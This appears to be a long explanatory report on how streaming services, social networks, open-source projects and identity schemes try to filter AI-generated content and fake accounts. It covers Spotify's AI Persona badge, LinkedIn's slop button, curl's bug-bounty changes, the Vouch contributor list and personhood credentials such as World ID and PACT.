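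In September 2026 Spotify began adding an "AI Persona" badge to artists whose public identity appears to be a lifelike AI invention. Artists can declare this themselves, and a review team examines other profiles, starting with those above a certain audience size. By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations. Unlike Gmail with most senders, it both notifies the artists it labels and lets them appeal.

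The badge describes who the artist is, not how the music was made. A musician who generates every note with AI but performs under her own name and photograph wouldn't get one, while a songwriter who uses a realistic AI-generated face might. Spotify covers the music itself through "AI Credits", in which artists choose whether to disclose their use of AI. This avoids accusing anyone based on a classifier's score, but it relies on honest disclosure from the artists with the most reason to hide their use of AI.

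Another badge, "Verified by Spotify", works a little like an allowlist. Spotify has given it to hundreds of thousands of artists, most of them independent, including more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for. Newcomers whom nobody searches for yet are the least likely to have the badge, although they most need to prove they are human.

*Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reports that two well-known AI acts, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, had gone unlabelled on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. Sienna Rose released ten albums between September and December 2025 and placed three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before people questioned whether it was human, according to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*.

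### Musicians who had to prove they were human

Independent musicians usually reach streaming services through a distributor, which delivers their songs to all of them. In April 2026, the distributor TuneCore questioned whether *Pillars*, the new record by the American metalcore band Zao, used generative AI. Zao had used TuneCore for more than ten years, but at first it couldn't reach a person who could explain the problem. 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese news article about musicians suspected of using AI, reports that the band published its recording files to clear its name.

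TuneCore also flagged a song by the veteran Jamaican performer Papa Michigan. He responded with a video showing the studio and the musicians who played on the track, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). He and Zao could offer good evidence because they record with other people in a studio. Someone who makes electronic music alone on a laptop has less to show, though saved project files help.

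Distributors have reasons to be strict about AI music. In April, TuneCore's parent company, Believe, said it would block music from unlicensed generators, and partial use of AI may now break its rules. In September, Universal Music Group sued another distributor, DistroKid, accusing it of spreading infringing recordings and low-quality AI content, which DistroKid denies. Letting AI songs through therefore risks a lawsuit from the largest record company, while wrongly refusing an unknown singer mostly risks angering her. Writing about DistroKid in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, Gouveia (2026) complained that the industry was deleting real artists because its software couldn't tell who was human.

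King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, argues that platforms treat detectors' estimates as verdicts. A score of "93% human" is a strong result, but a company that demanded 95% would still reject the song. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, goes further and says the tools do more harm than good. The evidence so far doesn't establish that, because these reports describe a handful of cases, while tens of millions of tracks have been flagged. Obscure musicians rarely make the news, though, so there are probably many more cases than anyone has reported.

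Listeners make the same mistake without software. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years' experience, asked 210 strangers to review his new version of a song he had released in 2010. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, and some reviewers doubted that he had made it. One Reddit community collects the names of musicians it suspects of using AI. Like the volunteer blocklists on Bluesky, this list can turn one confident guess into a lasting accusation.

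Musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of a Bulgarian folk song during the pandemic. YouTube took her video down after an AI music company claimed copyright over the recording, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026).

### LinkedIn's slop button

In July 2026 Pangram classed more than 40% of the long LinkedIn posts it analysed as fully AI-generated. LinkedIn accepts AI help in principle. But according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, the company targets generic AI-written posts and comments, automation tools, and videos made to attract attention. If its system classes a post as generic, LinkedIn stops recommending it beyond the author's direct connections, who can still see it.

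LinkedIn said that in early tests the system correctly flagged generic posts 94% of the time. The Next Web pointed out that LinkedIn published nothing on false positives, and without that figure the 94% is hard to interpret. It could mean that the system catches 94% of generic posts, while also flagging an unknown number of other posts. Or it could mean that 94% of flagged posts are generic, in which case 6 in every 100 demotions are mistakes.

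On 30 July 2026 LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", and that users' reports would help LinkedIn adjust its models. Gmail uses spam reports in much the same way.

Members clicked LinkedIn's AI slop button more than a million times in about two weeks, and Srinivasan said views of what LinkedIn classifies as slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* presented this as a sign that the tool was having some effect. The drop is weak evidence of that because LinkedIn decides both which posts count as slop and how widely to show them, so it mainly measures how far LinkedIn has demoted posts it had already chosen to demote. A narrower definition of slop would also lower the figure. LinkedIn changed its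 detection systems over the same period, and TechSpot noted that the company hadn't said whether the volume of AI content was falling. Showing the button's own effect would require a comparison with members whose feeds didn't use the reports.

Members' reports of slop are unreliable. Shaib and colleagues found that even professional editors barely agreed on which texts were slop, and members may also report posts by people they dislike. Srinivasan said that LinkedIn had built safeguards against unfair targeting but didn't describe them. Authors can now see in their statistics when others have reported a post as slop, but this doesn't tell them whether LinkedIn reduced the post's reach as a result.

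### Snapchat's rule and users' own controls

At the end of July 2026, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of public videos. People can still upload them, but Snapchat will show them only to users who already follow the creator, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. This rule is simpler than LinkedIn's because it depends only on how a video was made. Snapchat doesn't have to judge a video's quality, so it treats original and repetitive AI videos the same way.

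Snap's announcement *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) states that "no detection system is perfect" but gives no error rate. Snap allows videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools to stay in the recommendations, with a label.

Other platforms leave part of the decision to users. Pinterest users can reduce the AI-generated content in their feeds topic by topic. TikTok announced a similar control in November 2025, and Hutchinson reports that it has since expanded its labelling and its programmes to teach users about AI. In July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers run Pangram on a post or comment and draw their own conclusions.

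These controls limit the harm of a mistake, since a wrongly flagged picture disappears only for people who asked to see less AI content. That group could still be large, as 41% of streaming users in Deezer's 2026 survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. The platform also still chooses the detector, and a Pinterest user who distrusts it can't subscribe to a different one, as Bluesky users can with labelers.

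Central filtering of this kind also takes resources that smaller sites lack. Digg, a site where users share links, shut down its app and laid off staff in March 2026. Rogelberg reports that within hours of Digg's trial launch, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from the site.

### Selling the tools and filtering the output

LinkedIn has encouraged the kind of writing it now demotes, which The Next Web described as "building the firehose and the filter at the same time". For some time its members could click a prominent button that "enhanced" a post with AI. LinkedIn removed it only when it introduced the slop button, replacing it with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, is also a major investor in OpenAI. The Decoder reported that only days before LinkedIn announced its crackdown, Microsoft had demonstrated a new Copilot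 feature for AI-assisted writing on LinkedIn, using a very generic post.

Snapchat's exemption for its own tools is defensible on practical grounds, because the company knows exactly what those tools did to a video and can label it accurately, whereas it has to guess about other companies' tools. Still, the exemption rewards creators for using Snapchat's products. Spotify has a similar conflict of interest. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) reports that Spotify is expanding its own AI products while cutting AI tracks from recommendations.

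Meta can filter its own generators' output because it can recognise the Content Seal watermark. But Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that Muse Image and Muse Video would greatly expand what people could discover on Meta's platforms, so the company has little reason to use the watermark to show people less AI content.

Deezer and Pangram produce many of the most quoted figures on AI content. Both sell AI detectors, and they can sell more licences if the problem looks large and their tools look accurate. Their figures may well be right, but outsiders can't check them without access to the same uploads.

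Bluesky publishes how many users appeal its moderation decisions, but Deezer, LinkedIn and Snapchat announced their measures without comparable figures or false positive rates. A streaming service could estimate its false positive rate inexpensively by running its detector on songs released before 2022, as Visokay and colleagues did with old web pages. This might underestimate the rate for new music, because many musicians now use AI tools to polish their own recordings, but it would give wrongly flagged artists a number to cite when they appeal.

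## Vouching for contributors to open-source software

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. A stranger who wants to fix a bug sends a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge into the code or reject. Someone who only wants to report a problem opens an issue, a public discussion thread on the project's page. Much of this work happens on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site.

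Chatbots have made pull requests much quicker to write than to review. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, said in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* that he used to get perhaps one bad pull request every six months, and that it now felt like one every two weeks. That would be a 13-fold increase, though it is only his impression. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in 2026. These figures count only merged pull requests, so they don't show how many bad ones maintainers had to read and reject.

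### curl stops paying for bug reports

The best published record of the problem comes from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019, curl began a "bug bounty" programme, which paid people who reported security vulnerabilities through the platform HackerOne. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the maintainers had to examine more than 20 reports to find one.

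Stenberg tried milder remedies first. According to LWN, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. He also considered charging a small fee for each report, but decided that international payments would be too much trouble and that a fee would deter some people with real findings. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

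In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that AI slop was no longer a problem for curl. Almost every reporter now used AI, but 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Ending the payments probably helped, but Stenberg's evidence doesn't prove it. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports to other open-source programmes that paid, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, so money alone can't explain why curl had so many bad reports. AI tools also improved over the same months, and curl moved its reporting to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne in March.

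The good reports were more work than the bad ones had been. By late spring curl was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg's wife had voiced concern about his working hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Reports stayed rare in the following weeks, though by mid-August he had banned another reporter whose AI had misled him (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*).

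In November an AI scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. A rule against AI-assisted reports would have kept out many of the real ones and left curl's users exposed to those vulnerabilities.

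Stenberg suspected that curl would eventually need to judge reporters by their past behavior, including in other projects. Hashimoto had already built a tool for this, though he designed it mainly for pull requests.

### How Vouch works

Hashimoto released the tool, called Vouch, in February 2026. In his announcement, which he posted as mitchellh, he credited the idea to Pi, an open-source AI coding tool. Pi closes outsiders' pull requests automatically and keeps a list of approved contributors, and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites both practices in its study of contribution guidelines. Vouch lets any project do something similar. Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) reproduces the documentation, which describes these steps:

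1. The project keeps a plain text file with one username on each line. A minus sign before a name marks that person as denounced, and the maintainers can add a reason.
2. When someone opens a pull request, a program looks up the username and finds that the person is vouched, denounced or unknown. It lets bots and anyone with write access (permission to change the code) through automatically.
3. In strict mode, the program closes pull requests from unknown and denounced people. In a milder mode, it closes only those from denounced people. Projects can apply the same check to issues.
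4. An authorised person changes the list by writing "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment, and the program then edits the file.

By default, people can vouch for others if they have write access or GitHub's triage role, which lets them sort issues but not change the code. A later release by mitchellh lets a project name these people in a separate file instead. People on the ordinary list can propose changes but can't vouch for anyone else.

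Suppose Priya finds a bug in a program whose maintainers use Vouch in strict mode. She sends a pull request, and Vouch closes it because her name isn't in the file. She then opens an issue introducing herself and describing the bug and her fix. A maintainer replies "vouch", and Vouch adds her name to the file. She reopens her pull request, and it passes the check. A maintainer still has to review her code and may reject it. If the project also closes issues from unknown people, she has to introduce herself somewhere else, such as the project's discussion board.

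Now suppose Omar sends the same project a large AI-written change that he can't explain. A maintainer denounces him with the reason "Submitted AI slop". A second project has set Vouch to read the first project's list, so it closes Omar's pull requests too, although its maintainers have never dealt with him. A third project, which doesn't read the list, treats him like anyone else. Hashimoto hopes for these "ripple effects" and wants projects with shared values to form a web of trust.

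Omar can also open a new account. In the milder mode this lets him back in, as it did curl's banned reporters. In strict mode the new account is unknown, so he has to introduce himself again, but so does every honest newcomer. Strict mode is therefore a version of the rule that Friedman and Resnick found hard to avoid when people can easily take new names.

### Who can let people in

Vouch puts tighter limits on fake accounts than most webs of trust do. Someone who deceives a maintainer gets one account onto the list, and that account can't bring in others. Sharing lists weakens this protection. If a project reads ten other lists with 200 names each, it may accept up to 2,000 people its own maintainers have never assessed, and an attacker needs to deceive only the least careful maintainer of those ten lists.

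An index called Vouchbook pools all the lists. Its developer, who posts as rosslazer, explained in *Show HN* that it collects every public Vouch file on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from projects that many GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked. He planned to let projects approve contributors automatically from these scores. One commenter objected that anyone could create a batch of projects, vouch for himself in all of them and buy stars. The commenter suggested ranking people by the variety of projects that vouched for them, much as PageRank ranks web pages. But an attacker can just as easily make the invented projects varied, and link farms defeated PageRank in the same way, so the index would need a starting set of projects that somebody had checked.

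The commenter's other objection has no such remedy. If one small contribution to a famous project earned a higher score than long-term work on an obscure one, newcomers would have a reason to neglect small projects, which often need help most.

### Controls on GitHub and Tangled

In February, GitHub (2026) announced that each project could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access. These options are harsh because a maintainer who wants a pull request from a promising stranger must first give the stranger permission to change the code. Vouch avoids this by keeping a list of people who may propose changes, separate from those with write access.

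In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a cap on how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once in a project, with exemptions for a list of trusted people. Later that month, it let projects restrict issues to collaborators (GitHub, 2026). In August, it extended the cap to all of an organisation's projects together (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

A cap on open pull requests works well for honest enthusiasts who send too many, and it doesn't require newcomers to know anybody. It is less effective against fake accounts, because someone with 100 accounts can have 300 pull requests open in a project that caps each account at three. One account can also send a few pull requests to each of hundreds of projects, and GitHub says it is still exploring ways to catch this.

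GitHub's exemption lists are also a risk if someone steals a trusted account. The maintainers of GRASS, a mapping program, set their cap at 20 and left the exemption list empty. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told colleagues that this would protect the project even if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

Tangled, a smaller code host that uses the same technology as Bluesky, has vouching built in. According to *2026-19* (2026), a note by one of its developers, the site invites anyone who receives a pull request to vouch for or denounce the sender. It attaches the pull request to that judgement as evidence, which the reviewer's "circle" can see. Someone who sees that a colleague has denounced Omar can therefore look at the code that prompted it. In Vouch, by contrast, reasons are optional and can be as short as two words.

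| | Whom it stops | Who decides | Effect on other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouch, strict mode | Anyone not on the list | Maintainers and people they authorise | Projects that read the list apply its judgements |
| Tangled's vouches | Depends on how others use the evidence | Whoever receives a pull request | The reviewer's circle sees the judgement |
| GitHub's collaborators-only setting | All outsiders | The project's administrators | None |
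| GitHub's cap | Outsiders who already have too many open pull requests | The administrators of the project or organisation | None outside the organisation |

### What is known about results

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many projects use Vouch, how many submissions it has turned away or how many of those were good. GitHub users had starred it 3,024 times by 16 February 2026, 11 days after Hashimoto created the project, but starring a project takes one click and doesn't mean anyone installed it. That month, Vouchbook's developer wrote that there was "so little adoption" that he had used the simplest possible scoring. Vouch's documentation still described it as experimental at the time.

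In *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, Hashimoto (2026) announced in April that Ghostty, the first project to plan on using Vouch, was leaving because of frequent outages. On the day he wrote the post, a failure in GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated tasks, had kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours. Vouch's GitHub checks run on the same service. A project can easily move Vouch's text file to another host, but the entries are usernames on a particular site, so the project has to work out which new accounts belong to the people it trusted.

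The evidence for GitHub's cap is only testimony. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said it had "helped us want to review pull requests again", and maintainers of Homebrew and OpenClaw also praised it. GitHub quoted all three in an article promoting the feature. The article included no figures on the volume of contributions or on how many good ones were lost.

Other projects have chosen blunter rules. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that tldraw and Flue automatically close outside pull requests and ask people to propose changes in issues or discussions. Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accepts public pull requests, though AI may not be the only reason, according to the study. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) describes a limit of three open pull requests per contributor at Kilo Code and a temporary rule at PocketBase that only existing collaborators may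 send pull requests. These rules are easier to run than a list of trusted people, which may be one reason Vouch hasn't spread further.

### Newcomers, denunciations and friends

A list of trusted people is hardest on honest newcomers who know nobody. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Hashimoto's answer, which is that getting vouched should be easy. In his own projects, people only have to introduce themselves in an issue and say how they would like to contribute. This is much kinder than requiring them to know an insider, and it keeps out anyone who submits pull requests in bulk without reading the rules.

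But a chatbot can write a polite introduction as quickly as it can write code. If maintainers accept every introduction, Vouch stops only people who don't bother to write one. If they question each newcomer closely, they spend the time the tool was meant to save. Hashimoto claims only that Vouch mainly stops "low-effort drive-by contributions". But a person who fixes one bug and never comes back is also making a drive-by contribution, and some of these people won't think a small fix is worth an introduction.

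*You can contribute if you* (2026) raises two concerns about contribution policies that also apply to vouching. Some people can take part only with AI's help, so policies shouldn't exclude them for using it. Projects also need future maintainers, who traditionally learned the work and earned trust by contributing. Vouch doesn't detect AI, so an AI-assisted newcomer can get onto a list like anyone else if the maintainers are willing.

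The essay *private open source* (2026) likens vouching to children letting a new friend join their mischief because one of them knows her. It also suggests moving some project conversations to more private places that are harder for AI tools to read. That might make regular members more comfortable, but it would also make it harder for a stranger to find someone to vouch for her.

Shared denunciations can do more lasting harm than a missing vouch. Priya can fix her absence from a list with one message, but Omar may have to persuade the maintainers of a project that has already blocked him, and his name stays in a public file beside an accusation. Vouch's documentation describes how to remove someone from the list but gives no procedure for an appeal. Hashimoto leaves such policies to each project and wrote that he was "not the value police for the world". That is fair for a single project,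 whose maintainers owe nobody a review, but it doesn't help someone blocked by several projects that all read the same list. A project could reduce this risk by importing only other projects' vouches and deciding for itself whom to block. It would have to deal with known spammers itself, though strict mode would turn them away as unknown.

Maintainers may also vouch for their friends. Ordinary members can't vouch, which limits this because a clique can grow only through people the project already trusts. Anyone who dislikes the result can also copy the code and start a rival project. But if hundreds of other projects used the list, its maintainers would have influence over people who never chose them, as happened with Spamhaus in email.

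### Reputation that someone can buy or build

GitHub plans to let people exceed a project's cap automatically if they meet certain conditions, such as having an old enough account, belonging to an organisation or having had a pull request merged in the same project. This would spare maintainers from keeping lists by hand. However, an attacker can wait for an account to age or buy an old one, and can create his own organisation. An earlier merged pull request is better evidence because a maintainer had to accept it, but it may only have corrected a spelling mistake.

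A patient attacker can earn a genuine reputation. XZ Utils is data-compression software included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful patches. Other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. Most users had not yet received either version.

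A vouching system would have let Tan in. Collin could have vouched for him on the basis of years of good work, and the kind of evidence that Tangled attaches would have made the case look stronger. Once Tan had write access, Vouch would have skipped the check. It's FOSS notes that a manipulator who gets vouched for still can't merge his own code, because reviewers must do that, but by 2024 Tan was one of the reviewers. If other projects had used XZ Utils' list of vouched contributors, Tan could have contributed to them too.

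Tan's campaign took more than two years, and the effort required has probably deterred many imitators. That effort may be falling, since curl's experience shows that AI tools can now produce large numbers of useful security reports, and an attacker could use similar tools to build helpful records for dozens of accounts at once. Projects could respond by having a second person check every release, including those by trusted maintainers, but many small projects have no second person.

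## Credentials that prove a person stands behind an account

Someone with dozens of accounts can exploit a vouching scheme by building a good record for each one. Central filters have the same weakness, because a banned user can sign up again under a new name. Both would work better if each person could hold only a few identities, but the checks that websites once used to limit accounts are failing.

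### Why puzzles and phone numbers no longer work

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Porcelli recounts that by 2010 spammers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand. Programs can now pass every challenge in one version of Google's reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) also found problems with other checks. Attackers can get around phone verification with virtual numbers, and AI can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence. Subscription fees keep out poorer users but don't stop the most profitable abuse.

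Bots generated more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Thales (2026), Imperva's parent company, attributed 40% of all traffic to bad bots and 13% to benign automation. Cloudflare's own count also attributed 47% of requests for web pages to people. Both Imperva and Cloudflare sell protection against bots.

Digg ran into this problem when it reopened to the public on 14 January 2026. Its users vote on links, so anyone with many accounts can decide what other users see. Chowdhry (2026), in *Digg*, reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors, but automated accounts still manipulated posts, comments and votes. Digg closed the site on 14 March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" number of bots, according to the Daily Dot, but also said Digg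 hadn't found the right market for its product. Bots were probably not the only cause, since a new site also has to draw people away from sites they already use.

### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues, led by researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed that trusted institutions issue personhood credentials. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, after a check that involves something offline, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document. Nobody could trace how the holder used it, even if the issuer and the websites pooled their records.

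Suppose a government office gives Ana a credential after seeing her passport. When she joins a forum, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential without showing which one, and gives the forum a pseudonym that works only there. If the forum bans her and she tries to rejoin, her phone can produce only the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse her. On another forum she has a different pseudonym, and the two forums can't tell that both pseudonyms belong to the same person.

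The limit applies to each issuer separately. If the forum accepts credentials from five issuers, Ana could open five accounts. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that people can choose one they trust, but every extra issuer gives an attacker another identity.

### How the Clear Human Web would work

Porcelli's Clear Human Web, which he revised at the end of October 2026, is one of the most detailed plans for putting this idea into practice. It builds on an EU law that requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds identity data, which the state issues once per person. Porcelli's plan has four steps:

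1. Once per period, the person's browser asks an issuer for tokens. The wallet proves that it holds a valid state identity without revealing a name or date of birth. It also supplies a pseudonym that it uses only with that issuer.
2. The issuer signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them. It records only the pseudonym and how often it has supplied tokens to it.
3. When the person visits a participating site, her browser spends one token. The site checks the issuer's signature and rejects any token it has already received.
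4. The site opens a session, during which she can read as much as its speed limit allows. Tokens expire when the issuer changes its key at the end of the period.

The second step uses a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised for untraceable payments. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones follow the same rules. In this example, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, an exponent it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3, which gives back the original number.

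Ana's browser picks 19 as a token and hides it by multiplying it by 2³ to get 152, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. The issuer signs 20 and returns 26. The browser halves this to get 13, which is a valid signature on 19 because 13³ is 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 33. The issuer sees only 20 and 26, and the site sees only 19 and 13. A different multiplier could have turned a different token into the same 20, so the issuer can't recognise Ana's token even if the site shows it.

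The site therefore learns from the token only that some issuer checked a person. If each country has its own issuer, the token also reveals the visitor's country. The site can still link her visits through her network address unless she hides it.

A person can open at most as many sessions on a site as she has tokens from the issuers it accepts. But the same tokens have to cover all her reading elsewhere, so issuers would need to set *k* high. With 300 tokens a month, one-hour sessions and a limit of ten pages a minute, one person's program could still fetch 180,000 pages a month from a single site. These limits would slow down a company copying the whole web, but they would still let one person generate far more traffic than an ordinary visitor.

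Today's wallets weaken the limit further because a user can delete a pseudonym, create another and collect a new set of tokens. A site also can't ban anyone, since it can identify sessions but not the people behind them. Porcelli's ideal version would fix both problems by giving each person one pseudonym per site and period, without an issuer. The parts have been designed, but no current wallet supports them all.

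### World's iris scans

World, a project of Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, already issues a credential called World ID. To get one, a person looks into a device called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and face and turns their iris pattern into a numeric code. They receive a World ID if nobody with a matching code has enrolled before. Tools for Humanity says the Orb then deletes the images and leaves an encrypted copy on the person's device.

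When a website asks for proof, the person's phone computes a code from her secret key and an identifier for that site and purpose. According to World DAO's copy of the project's white paper, the same person always produces the same code for the same site and purpose. Codes for different sites or purposes don't reveal that they belong to one person. A site can therefore allow one account per person and make a ban last, which the Clear Human Web can't yet do.

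About 17.9 million people had verified themselves with World ID by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a site that required World ID would exclude almost everyone. Tinder, Zoom and Docusign were testing or planning to use it, and each company chooses how strict a check to require. The foundation behind World raised $52 million in July by selling its cryptocurrency, according to Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026).

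### PACT's accounts and subscriptions

Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, and partners including Cloudflare and Google's Chrome team have sketched a system called PACT. It relies on things that are hard to get in large numbers, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. It doesn't try to establish that anyone is a unique person.

A company that has such a relationship with a user, which Mozilla calls an Anchor, gives her browser anonymous endorsements. When she visits another site, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential that contains a hidden counter. A Moderator, which runs the counter, can raise it after good behaviour and lower it after abuse, but never sees its value. The site learns only whether the visitor is within its limit.

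One Moderator can serve many sites, so a user's good conduct on one improves her access to the others. This would make PACT a reputation system as well as an identity check. Mozilla concedes that large Moderators would concentrate power, as anti-abuse companies do now, but says each site could switch to another Moderator.

To protect privacy, the Moderator learns only that an Anchor it trusts endorsed a visitor, not which one. It must therefore give every newcomer the same initial access, which Mozilla says has to be set for the weakest Anchor. An attacker would look for that Anchor and open accounts there. The Moderator would also struggle to tell which Anchor was letting attackers in, so Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that score each Anchor without identifying users.

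| | Who issues | What a site learns | Identities per person on one site | What an attacker would rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Human Web | An issuer that checks a state identity | An accepted issuer checked a person | Up to *k* sessions per issuer and period, more with today's wallets | People's spare tokens |
| World | Tools for Humanity's Orbs | A code that stays the same on that site | One, if the site requires the iris check | People who have enrolled at an Orb |
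| PACT | Any company whose Anchor the Moderator trusts | Whether the visitor is within the limit | No fixed limit | Accounts with the weakest accepted Anchor |

### The rented people of Idena

A credential can prove that a person exists without preventing someone else from using it. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and one share of its rewards. Every one to three weeks, all members had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Hardly anyone could take the test for two accounts at once, and bots failed it throughout the period studied in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

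Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, which a seller could withdraw as soon as the buyer had paid. So operators known as "puppeteers" instead paid people to take the test and kept the secret keys to their accounts. One Russian operator said in 2020 that he had found more than 500 willing people. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of almost half of the rewards.

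The blockchain records don't show what the account holders knew or earned. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred from batches of simultaneous transfers that the operators held the keys, and took the lack of complaints as a sign that few members had knowingly agreed to this. Some may have been content to let an operator handle the technical work. But Nikulin co-founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

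The project's remedies didn't work. Watermarks on the tests, meant to show people what they were taking part in, had little effect. From March 2021, accounts could openly join a pool if they gave up their votes. This made pools visible and protected votes, but made pools cheaper to run. The share of the network in pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022.

Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated median wages of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where puppeteers operated. If a round took half an hour, an operator paying those wages would have spent about 36 cents per account in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia. The median reward per round was $14. Idena's payments therefore funded most of the abuse, and a credential that earned its holder nothing would be less attractive to puppeteers. World is closer to Idena in this respect, because it has rewarded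 enrolment with its cryptocurrency.

Having to rent credentials would still make attacks much more expensive than they are now. On the blockchain Base, 1,000 fake ratings of an AI agent cost about $2.70. If each rating had to come from a different person, they would cost $360 at 36 cents each, or $25,000 at $25 each, the median price that Porcelli cites from a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud. Those costs would stop someone from inflating the score of an agent with almost no customers, but not a fraud that brings in millions.

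The price of fake visitors also depends on how many tokens each person can rent out. At $25 per person, 1,000 fake visitors to one site would cost $25,000 if each person had one token. With 300 tokens each, four people could supply them for $100. World asks users to confirm their identity with a face check, which should stop a buyer from using a stolen or purchased ID without its owner. The buyer could still pay the owner to look into the camera, and Idena's puppets turned up for every test.

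### Who decides who counts

The main argument for credentials like these is Douceur's result that fake identities can't be ruled out without a central authority. The credentials could also make it easier for newcomers to take part in systems that use distributed reputation. A software project using Vouch could accept pull requests from strangers and block only those who abused its trust, since those people couldn't return under new names. Small Mastodon servers could reopen registration without letting in another wave of randomly named accounts.

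Privacy limits this benefit. Vouch's shared denunciations work because a contributor has the same username in every project. If Omar had a different, unlinkable pseudonym in each, a second project couldn't recognise him from the first project's list. Projects could agree to share one pseudonym per person, but then anyone could follow Omar from project to project. PACT avoids the choice by letting one Moderator carry Omar's standing across sites, which makes the Moderator powerful.

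The party that issues identities also has power over people who have done nothing wrong. EFF's *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) notes that people can't control how a government issues their ID and can't make their own. Under the Clear Human Web, a state that revoked someone's identity would stop her from getting new tokens, although those she already held would work until the end of the period. A state that ran the issuer would know who had tokens but not what those people read. A dishonest issuer could sign tokens for machines, and every site that accepted its tokens would let the machines in until someone removed the issuer from the list of accepted issuers. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain that list.

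Companies can abuse such power too. Mozilla criticises Apple's version of anonymous tokens, in use since 2022, because only devices running software Apple approves can get them. The company that makes World's Orb also decides where to put the devices.

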